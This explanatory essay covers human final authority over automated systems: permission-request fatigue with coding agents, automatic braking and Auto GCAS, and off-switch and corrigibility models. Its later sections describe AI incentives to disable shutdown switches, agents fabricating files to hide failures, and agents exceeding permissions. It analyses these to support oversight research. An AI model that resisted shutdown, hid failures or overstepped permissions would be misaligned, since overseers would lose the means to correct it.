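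Coding agents can also ask for permission before individual actions, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people exercise more real authority over a plan than over the individual steps that follow.

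Anthropic tested people's attention to permission requests more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. The rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

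Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people, not a change measured within each person, and may partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests. The testers were also not working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. A full comparison with human review would also require knowing how often each blocks safe commands.

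Reviews of finished code may show a similar trend. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use and comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Reviewers may have become less careful, but they may also have received better code or learned which mistakes to expect. Someone would have to check the approved code for errors to distinguish between these explanations.

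Some users stop approving each step but still supervise the agent. According to notes by jc-aiwiki on an earlier Anthropic report, new users fully auto-approve about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong. Part of the increase in automatic approval may also come from users changing a default that requires manual approval, according to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). These figures don't show whether users interrupt the right actions.

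Mitchell and colleagues argue that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", and that supervising AI wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent, and tired users then reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, s could then fall while the approval rate stayed high. This risk is plausible but has not been measured, and developers could reduce it by checking approved work independently before training on it.

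### What could keep the authority real?

The Straits Times mentions that aviation encourages pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. Doctors who occasionally work without AI for the same reason will make more mistakes if the software is better than they are. Suppose doctors get 90 per cent of plans right with the software and 80 per cent without it. If they handle 50 of every 1,000 plans alone, they will get five more wrong. They could avoid this by practising on past cases instead. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice but do not establish how much is enough.

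A doctor with ten hours to review 600 plans can give each one a minute, or sample 60 and give each ten minutes. Suppose one minute gives her a 5 per cent chance of working out the options and ten minutes gives her 50 per cent. If she samples at random, with e at 0.9 and s at 0.8, her authority is worth an average of 0.009B per plan either way. Sampling directly improves the result only if she is more than ten times as likely to work out the options in ten minutes as in one, or if she chooses the plans better than at random.

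If the hospital can identify a tenth of plans for which s is only 0.2, reviewing those raises the average to 0.036B. She should still review some plans at random to look for errors in plans nobody suspects, though a small sample will usually miss rare errors.

**Review by outcome.** Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent starts work without approval and the person can stop it later, at some loss. She intervenes only when stopping the work would prevent a larger loss, so she can save her attention for serious cases. This suits code that a developer can quickly restore, provided the damage shows up soon, but it is a poor safeguard for a drug dose that can't be reversed. Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to single decisions, since a patient may recover despite a bad plan or get worse despite a good one. But outcomes across many patients, unlike approval rates, can show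 whether the software's plans are getting worse.

More time does little to help a doctor who has no information beyond the software's own summary of the record. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. They also advise against choosing reviewers who benefit when the work is approved.

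A doctor who can't work out the best plan herself can still keep some real authority if she has independent information. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed person can refuse to approve a proposal until the agent provides verifiable evidence that rules out a harmful option. For example, the doctor could refuse to sign any dose without a kidney test result directly from the laboratory. A second AI system could also help her find plans to question, but not if it relies on the same faulty record.

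## When should a machine act without or against the person?

A doctor can withhold her signature until the laboratory confirms a test result, but a driver about to hit the car in front can't wait for evidence and may not be looking at the road. The driver has authority but no time to use it, so engineers have had to decide whether the car should act on its own.

The traditional answer is that the human must keep final authority over the automation. This is the central principle of human-centred automation, a design approach that took shape in aviation around 1990, and David Woods and Charles Billings both advocated it. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, bases this principle on responsibility. US regulations give the captain almost unlimited authority because he answers for the safety of the flight. To use that authority, he must take an active part in the flight, know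 what is happening and be able to monitor automation that behaves predictably. Inagaki (2015), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving*, adds the practical reason that a pilot who needed permission for an emergency manoeuvre might get it too late.

Even Billings thought that automation had to perform tasks too urgent for people to handle, and noted that landings in very poor visibility already depended on it. But pilots choose to start such a landing. It is harder to justify a machine that takes over without instruction, or that blocks what the person is trying to do.

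In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. They consider a driver who fails to do something the situation requires, or who is about to do something it rules out. In either case, the car can warn her or act. If it acts, it briefly takes authority over the brakes or steering. It also takes a little change authority, because it decides when to take them over.

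### Braking for a driver who has not reacted

Suppose the car in front slows sharply. The computer first has to recognise the danger, and then that the driver is not braking. If it detects both, it can sound a warning or apply the brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two detection steps fail independently and that braking in time always prevents the accident. When the danger is real and the driver has not reacted, the chances of preventing an accident are:

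warning: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds in time)

braking: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

If the computer detects danger 95 per cent of the time and a driver's inaction 99 per cent of the time, and drivers respond to 70 per cent of warnings, warnings prevent about 66 per cent of these accidents (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7). Automatic braking prevents about 94 per cent (0.95 × 0.99). These values are invented, but braking prevents more accidents than warnings whenever some drivers fail to respond.

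The computer can also see danger where there is none. A false warning annoys the driver, while false braking may cause the car behind to hit hers. Inagaki and Sheridan give the probabilities of such errors but do not attach costs to them. To find out when false braking outweighs the benefit, let p be the share of situations that are dangerous, D the probability of detecting a danger, F the probability of a false alarm in a safe situation, and R the probability that the driver responds to a warning. If L is the harm from an accident and K is the extra harm from false braking compared with a false warning, braking is better when

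p × D × (1 − R) × L > (1 − p) × F × K.

The left side is the harm from accidents that braking would prevent but a warning would not. The right side is the extra harm from braking in safe situations. The probability of detecting inaction cancels because it multiplies both sides.

The table applies this to a million situations in which the driver is not braking, 1,000 of them dangerous. With the values above, automatic braking prevents 282 more accidents than warnings do.

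| False alarms in safe situations | False brakings | Braking is better if K is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 2.9 accidents |
| 1 in 1,000 | 989 | 0.29 of an accident |
| 1 in 100 | 9,890 | 0.029 of an accident |
| 1 in 10 | 98,901 | 0.0029 of an accident |

With one false alarm in 10,000, false braking would have to do more harm than the accidents for a warning to be better than automatic braking. About 3 per cent as much harm is enough when the rate is one in 100. Automatic braking may therefore be right for a car with few false alarms, while a car with more should only warn the driver, even if both detect real dangers equally well.

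False alarms also make warnings less effective, because drivers learn to ignore them. If drivers responded to only 40 per cent of warnings, the advantage of braking would double to 564 accidents, and the limit on K would double too.

Braking has a further advantage over a warning because it can happen later. The computer can reduce false alarms by collecting information for longer, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. A car can do both by warning early and braking only if the driver has not responded and the danger remains at the last moment.

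### Blocking a lane change

In the second case, a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer now checks the driver first, for instance by detecting more frequent glances in the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. If it isn't, the computer can warn her or resist the manoeuvre with soft or hard protection. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but she can still change lanes by pushing harder. Hard protection ignores her steering for a while, and she cannot override it.

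In an invented example, the computer recognises 80 per cent of intended lane changes and 95 per cent of unsafe gaps, and mistakes 5 per cent of safe gaps for unsafe ones. Drivers give up the lane change 70 per cent of the time when the computer warns them and 80 per cent of the time when it stiffens the wheel.

| Response | Dangerous lane changes prevented | Safe lane changes wrongly opposed | Can the driver continue? |
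|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 53% | 4% | Yes |
| Soft protection | 61% | 4% | Yes, by pushing harder |
| Hard protection | 76% | 4% | No |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but its mistakes do the most harm. When it wrongly blocks the driver, she usually only misses a chance to change lanes. But if she is swerving to avoid a child the computer has not detected, the car blocks the action that could save the child. Soft protection leaves her the final authority, and its value depends on whether she overrides it more often when the computer is wrong than when it is right.

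Mistakes are also harder to avoid here than in the braking case. A car can measure whether its driver is pressing the brake pedal, but it has to infer whether she intends to change lanes. Drivers also disagree about which gaps are safe, so no single threshold suits them all.

Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, in which the computer blocks the driver's action, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The computer made no errors, so false alarms do not explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

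### Advice in the cockpit

Airliners usually warn pilots of a possible collision and leave them to act. Pilots have more time than drivers and far more training. According to *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005), the collision-avoidance system TCAS advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is 15 to 35 seconds from its closest approach, and pilots are expected to respond within 5 seconds. A ground-proximity system gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact.

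A pilot who is sure a TCAS advisory is wrong may reject it. But when both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. On 1 July 2002, two such aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew descended as TCAS advised. The other crew's TCAS advised a climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's earlier instruction to descend.

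The accident shows that a right to overrule can be dangerous when safety depends on two parties making matching choices. A rule that pilots must follow the TCAS advisory over the controller's instruction would have resolved the conflict with the pilots still at the controls, so the accident doesn't show that TCAS should have flown the aircraft.

A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, is a stronger case for automatic action. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust, but he did not retract the speed brakes, panels that slow the plane. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the accident, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. The system would have acted without an instruction, but it would have helped the pilot do what he was plainly trying to do.

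During a takeoff, who should decide can change within seconds. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches a certain speed, known as V1, the pilot should abort the takeoff. Above V1, the pilot should continue. Inagaki used a mathematical model to argue that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1, and that the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate, unsure whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, under this model, who should decide depends on the situation.

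### A jet that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It predicts the jet's path, compares it with a digital map of the terrain and warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, climbs and returns control.

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in a US Air Force magazine, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him to recover. He was less than four seconds from death when Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive. Keeping final authority with him would have been pointless because he couldn't use it.

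The Air Force ranked the requirements for the collision-avoidance system in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", which puts preventing a crash last. The system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, and it must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. Because an early takeover could ruin a deliberate low pass, the system waits until a crash is almost certain, which keeps false interventions rare.

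Test flights produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real use, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one recovery in 560 would fail. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 13 in *Auto GCAS*. These counts leave out any unnecessary takeovers and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they do not measure its overall effect. But they are good evidence of a benefit, because a jet seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash without it.

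The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force was slow to adopt it because the programme stopped after an analysis of accident data. In 2003, Pete Mapes, a military doctor and pilot, found that the analysis had counted accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates, the same kind of gap that limited the NTSB's study of captains. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

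The system also saves pilots who are conscious. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it saved a disoriented pilot over Alaska in 2020. A disoriented pilot may steer towards the ground while believing that he is climbing. According to Defence Blog, pilots can still override the system. This protects a pilot who can see that the system is wrong, but a confused pilot may switch off the help he needs.

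### Limits on what the pilot can do

Billings describes flight-envelope protection in the Airbus A320, whose computers reshape the pilot's commands and, in normal operation, prevent him from flying the aircraft outside set limits. This hard protection is milder than a full takeover because the pilot still chooses where to fly.

Billings regarded such limits as a way to make an aircraft tolerant of human error. They work well if no pilot would have good reason to cross them. If a pilot might need to, for instance to avoid a collision, the limit could lead to the loss of an aircraft that would otherwise only have been damaged. If the computer has incorrect readings of how the aircraft is flying, it may also resist the command that would keep the aircraft safe.

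### When the machine is wrong

Two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX illustrate this danger. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed it to make the aircraft handle like an earlier 737, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. In both accidents, a false sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crews could not overcome it.

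Comparing a system like this to automatic braking can make it look safer than it is. If a sensor sticks at a false value, every later check that relies on it will repeat the error. The chance of a second false intervention is then close to 100 per cent, rather than the one in 1,000 that the false-alarm rate would suggest, and the harm may grow each time. Designers can reduce this risk by comparing independent sensors and by limiting how often and how strongly the software can act.

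The crews kept formal authority over the aircraft, but they had to work out what was happening and respond correctly while it was diving. Inagaki describes a similar struggle at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He then tried to land by hand without cancelling the command, and the autopilot treated his force on the controls as a disturbance and pushed back harder. The aircraft stalled and crashed. At Nagoya the sensors were working, but the computer kept carrying out the pilot's own command after he had changed his mind.

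An override is of little use unless the person can recognise the problem and stop the machine in the time available. Soft protection is easier to override, because a driver can push against a stiff wheel without knowing which program is stiffening it or how to switch it off.

### Giving control back

A machine that takes over from a person must eventually return control, and Inagaki considers this most dangerous when the machine does so on its own initiative. For example, a car's lane-keeping system might switch itself off when the driver stops steering, to make her pay attention, which would leave nobody steering if she were asleep.

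The same problem arises when an automated car reaches conditions it cannot handle. It might ask the driver to take over in ten seconds and then release the wheel whether or not she is ready. Inagaki argues that the system should first confirm that she has understood and agreed. It could also slow down before asking to give her more time, much as the Electric Elves' agents postponed a meeting while they waited for an answer. If she still doesn't respond, the car needs a way to continue safely without her.

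### What makes a takeover defensible?

A machine's takeover is easiest to defend when the person cannot act in time, and the clearest case is an unconscious pilot. A distracted driver is nearly as clear a case, although the car has to infer that she won't react. The machine needs stronger evidence to override someone who is awake and has made a choice, because she may have information the machine lacks.

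The machine must also detect danger well enough that the harm it prevents outweighs the harm from its false interventions. Checking this requires a record of both, because a system that prevents many accidents may still do more harm than good if it also acts in millions of safe situations. The action should be brief and limited, and the result should be tolerable if the machine is wrong, as when a car brakes needlessly on an empty road. An aircraft that dives needlessly may kill everyone on board.

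The person should normally be able to override the machine with a simple, instinctive action. Hard protection, which the person can't override, needs a special justification, such as evidence that people in that situation mostly override the machine when it is right. The designers also have to show that the machine won't keep repeating the same error.

People still choose the machine's rules in advance. Engineers set the threshold at which a car brakes, and the Air Force decided that Auto GCAS should prioritize avoiding harm over preventing collisions. Inagaki would let a machine take a life-saving action without an instruction if the operator had approved such actions beforehand. In this sense, a person can keep authority over the rules while giving the machine authority over individual actions.

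But the person who chose the rule is often not the one operating the machine. A driver who buys a car with automatic braking may never learn when the system will brake. Inagaki notes that drivers, unlike pilots, need no special training to use such features. Her consent means little if she doesn't know what she has agreed to. She should at least learn what the system may do, how to override it and when it will return control to her.

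### From reflexes to general AI systems

Automatic braking and Auto GCAS each respond to one kind of danger with one kind of action, much like a reflex. Engineers can test that action thousands of times, and almost everyone agrees on what counts as success. The record of such systems shows that a machine should sometimes act without a person's approval. It offers much less support for giving a general AI system the right to act whenever it judges that a person is making a mistake.

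A general system could intervene in many ways, and a good record with one kind of intervention is little evidence about the others. The 1,670 successful recoveries are evidence of how well Auto GCAS pulls up, but they don't measure how well it would choose a target or a route. A general system may also mistake a disagreement for an error. If a patient declines a drug because of its side effects, software that overrides the decision is not making up for a slow reaction. An agent that exceeds its permissions because it considers a task urgent also lacks the advance approval that makes a takeover defensible.

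In 1991, Billings expected AI to enter the cockpit slowly, after long trials in less critical uses. He also thought decision-making systems should probably not adapt through experience, because pilots would find them less predictable. Software was far weaker then, but his concern about predictability still applies to systems whose behaviour changes with each update.

A general AI system could still have a narrow power to intervene. Suppose a hospital lets the system pause any drug order that looks like a dangerous overdose. If one order in 1,000 is dangerous, one false alarm occurs in 100, and the other values match the braking example, pausing is better than warning only if a needless delay does less than about 3 per cent as much harm as an overdose. Like the doctor's veto described earlier, this power suits orders that can wait, so the hospital could exempt emergency drugs and let the doctor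 release any paused order with one click. To justify the power, the hospital would have to test how well the system recognises overdoses and how much harm the pauses do. If the system could also replace the drug, the hospital would need similar evidence for each possible substitution.

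## Would a more capable AI have reason to defer to a person?

An override works only if the machine doesn't disable it. A driver can steer against a lane-keeping program because the program can't disconnect the steering wheel. A general AI agent that plans its own steps may find a way around its off switch, and it has a reason to look for one because it can't finish a task once it's switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". To have this reason, the agent needs only a goal and enough skill to work out what could stop it from reaching that goal, not a survival instinct.

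Researchers have tried two main ways to give a more capable AI a reason to defer. One is to leave the AI unsure what people want, so that letting them decide serves its own goal better. The other is to make deference a goal in itself that outranks the task.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action, worth U to her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

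If she never errs, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then at least as good as anything the robot can do alone:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the average result if she picks the better option in each case, and the right side is the best average the robot can get by picking one option for all cases. Waiting is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative, even if the robot is 99 per cent sure the action is good.

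Suppose an AI system manages a patient's medicines and could move her to a stronger drug. The change is worth +10 to her if she can live with the side effects and −50 if she can't. The system estimates a 10 per cent chance that she can't, so switching her without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If she never errs, she would refuse the drug in the bad case, so asking her first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

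Suppose an AI's planned action has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50, so acting alone is worth 4 on average. The AI could instead ask a person, who can approve the action or block it, and blocking it is worth 0. If she is as likely to block a good action as to approve a bad one, each with probability q, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.1 × 50 × q, or 9 − 14q. Asking is better than acting alone if q is below about 36 per cent.

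| Chance of the bad outcome | Acting | Asking a perfect judge | Asking someone who errs at rate q | Asking is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 9 − 14q | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 − 10.4q | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 9.99 − 10.04q | 0.5% |

The system therefore has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain. When the chance of harm is 1 per cent, she has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time to justify asking her. People in the puzzle experiments described earlier were right less often than that.

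A constant error rate is a crude assumption, because people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, the patient accepts the drug in 73 per cent of cases where it would help her and in fewer than 1 per cent where it would harm her. If the chance of harm is 10 per cent, asking her is worth 6.5, which is still more than acting without asking. If the chance is 1 per cent, asking is worth 7.2, compared with 9.4 for acting.

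When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting over its best alternative is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the probability that she reverses what the robot would have done alone. If the switch were triggered at random, s would be zero and waiting could never help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. There is little uncertainty about what the car should do, so σ is small. The toddler's use of a switch would depend little on how well the car was driving, so s is small too. The car therefore should not offer the toddler an off switch.

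### What if the AI is certain but wrong?

Suppose the system estimates a 1 per cent chance that the drug will cause harm, when the true chance is 10 per cent, and the patient errs 20 per cent of the time. The system calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and asking 7.8, so it acts. At the true chance of harm, acting is worth 4 and asking 6.2.

If the system makes the opposite mistake, it asks and gets 7.8 when it could have had 9.4. This loss is smaller, and her answers may eventually show that the system was too cautious. An overconfident system that has stopped asking no longer gets answers that could correct it.

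Designers can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence supports, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how obedience should change as a robot learns. In the paper's model, a person gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate what she wants. It then either follows the latest order or does what it estimates would be better for her. If she sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot serves her better than one that always obeys. It eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. The worse her orders are, the more she eventually gains from such a robot, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

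The robot can do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a patient dreads injections, but the software compares treatments only by effectiveness and price. If the injection is cheaper and more effective than the tablets, it comes out ahead no matter how the software weighs the two factors. The software will therefore treat her request for tablets as a mistake, however often she repeats it.

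In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving models too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with a good model should almost always follow a first order. If it often would not, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. They would eventually like robots to decide for themselves when to obey, but want them to err on the side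 of obedience until their models are more reliable.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, has a machine learn a person's goals from her behaviour. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, and that the same mistake can remove the AI's reason to obey the switch.

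In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the AI count the −50 as +54. The faulty AI prefers the risky plan whether it is worth +2 or −50 to her, so nothing it learns about her wishes can change its choice. If she tells it to stop, it learns only that the risky plan will lead to the outcome it counts as +54. She therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average of 2.5 across all games, which is more than she can gain in the rest.

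If the programmers hard-code the AI to stop on command, she can order the safe plan and stop the AI if it starts the risky one. She then gains 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will choose a route on which nobody can reach the switch if one is available, and the average result is then negative again.

Carey also shows that an AI can pass a test of whether it predicts people's choices and still have a serious error. Suppose the AI cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will predict perfectly that the person chooses an action with that name, then carry out the bad one every time. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, which is harder to achieve.

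### When the AI and the person know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. But a very capable AI would probably know a lot that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that it may then be best for the AI to act without her, even if she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal.

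In one example, a person asks an AI agent to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the agent knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

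If the agent always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks her only when it has the newer code.

But if the agent could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss. A party that can communicate everything it knows can therefore leave the decisions to the other. So an AI's superior knowledge is a reason for it to decide only to the extent that it cannot share that knowledge with the person.

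Sharing only some information can have the opposite effect. In some of Garber and colleagues' games, the best arrangement has the AI always wait, but adding one more message to those it can send changes this to almost never waiting. Giving the person more information can also reduce how often the AI should wait. These changes improve the result by the model's measure, so less deference isn't a problem in itself. It becomes a problem if the measure leaves out some of what the person wants, as Garber and colleagues warn it might.

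An AI may also know of a danger but fail to get the person to act on it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this. The retrieval is worth −840 to her if the shelf is unsafe and +430 if it is sound. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow it.

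In Tong's example, when a robot asks a person for permission, the result falls by 100. The robot does not ask, because she would say yes anyway, and a shelf may collapse. She would intervene only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34 per cent. If she knew that the robot asked only when it had found a hazard, she would stop it whenever it asked. This understanding improves the average result by 96.

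The example resembles the case of a first officer whose captain does not recognise a question as a warning. The problem arises partly because the model only lets the robot proceed or ask. The robot can't cancel the retrieval itself or report that the bracket is broken. A designer should give a real robot both of those options before relying on people to interpret its questions.

### Deference as a separate commitment

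An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five criteria that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not prevent people from pressing it, and does not try to get it pressed. Any agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it pursues its task as usual.

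These criteria are hard to satisfy together. An AI that gets a large reward for shutting down may do so when it should be working. Designers could instead set the reward to match what the AI expects from continuing, but Carey found that the AI's behavior could then depend on whether avoiding the button slightly lowered or raised its reward.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a more general result from Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions about how agents form preferences and plan, an agent will prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and cause its shutdown if it expects to do more good by being off. A capable AI would often have reason to expect that it would do more good by staying on.

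Nayebi's solution is to give the AI five separate goals, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The drug example shows how the first goal can outweigh the last. Suppose the system gets a bonus of W for asking and a penalty of W for acting without asking. Without these, acting can be better than asking by at most 10, when the system is certain that the drug suits the patient and that she would refuse it. Because the possible gain from the task has an upper limit, any W above 5 makes asking better, whatever the system believes about the drug or her judgement.

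The system will also ask when asking does harm. If the patient errs 70 per cent of the time, asking is worth 9 − 14 × 0.7 = −0.8, which is worse than doing nothing. Nayebi proves that an AI can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. To guarantee a benefit, he also assumes that the person switches the AI off whenever she expects its action to be worse than stopping, and that stopping does no harm on average. A supervisor who approves proposals without reading them would not satisfy the first assumption.

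### Can either kind of deference last?

Deference based on uncertainty can disappear as an AI learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information about people's wishes might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Critics call the end of this process "fully updated deference", because an AI that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

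Defenders reply that an AI that has correctly learned what a person wants will do what she wants, so she loses little if it stops asking. This is a good answer if the AI started with a model that could represent her wishes, but it fails for the software with no concept of dreading injections, because more data won't add the missing concept. The reply is also only about results, and people may have moral or legal grounds for keeping the decision even when the AI would choose well.

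A built-in commitment doesn't depend on a correct model of everything a person wants, but developers have to get it into the system. Nayebi notes that common ways of training language models combine obedience and other aims into a single learned score, so obedience is not guaranteed to prevail when they conflict. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls it an open question whether a system capable of resisting correction can be made corrigible. The five formal criteria for corrigibility may also be incomplete, since *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) includes an agent that provably meets them all but is still less corrigible than its designer would like.

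Nayebi replies that developers need to teach only a small set of safety goals, not all human values, and that small errors in learning them lead to only a small chance of failure. But his proof for a single decision assumes that the learned goals are nearly right in every possible situation. Tests can't establish that for situations nobody has thought of, and a more capable AI may find more of them. Still, developers can test whether an AI obeys a stop command much more easily than whether it understands everything people value.

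Designers can combine approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining uncertainty with preferences that leave some outcomes unranked and goals that no amount of a lesser goal can outweigh. An AI could use its uncertainty to decide when to ask and have a separate commitment to obey the answer. The medication system might make a routine change without asking but reverse it as soon as the patient objected. It would have to ask first about a drug whose effects she couldn't reverse, however certain it was.

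## What reasons besides accuracy favour human final authority?

Some defences of human authority rest on what AI can't yet do. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) holds that people must keep the final decision in many uses of AI, and points out that AI alone will not handle many complex or unfamiliar situations in the foreseeable future. That reason weakens as AI improves, but at least four other arguments would still apply if AI were better than any person at the task.

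To test these reasons, suppose a bank's AI system decides 100,000 loan applications a year and predicts repayment more accurately than any of the bank's loan officers.

### Who chooses the goals?

The system estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, but this doesn't settle whether to lend to her. If a repaid loan earns the bank 10 and a default costs it 50, then by the same reasoning as for LookOut's threshold, lending is profitable on average when p is below 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17 per cent. If the bank also values the benefit to the customer at 5 for each repaid loan, the limit rises to about 23 per cent. Two directors could accept all of the system's predictions and still disagree about an applicant with a 20 per cent risk, because they disagree about whether the bank should count benefits to its customers.

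A capable AI might become good at this part too. It could study what customers and staff care about and propose a limit that would seem fair to more of them than the directors' limit does. That would make it a valuable adviser, but the right to set a goal doesn't usually come from skill at predicting what people want, just as voters keep their votes even if a pollster can predict how they will use them.

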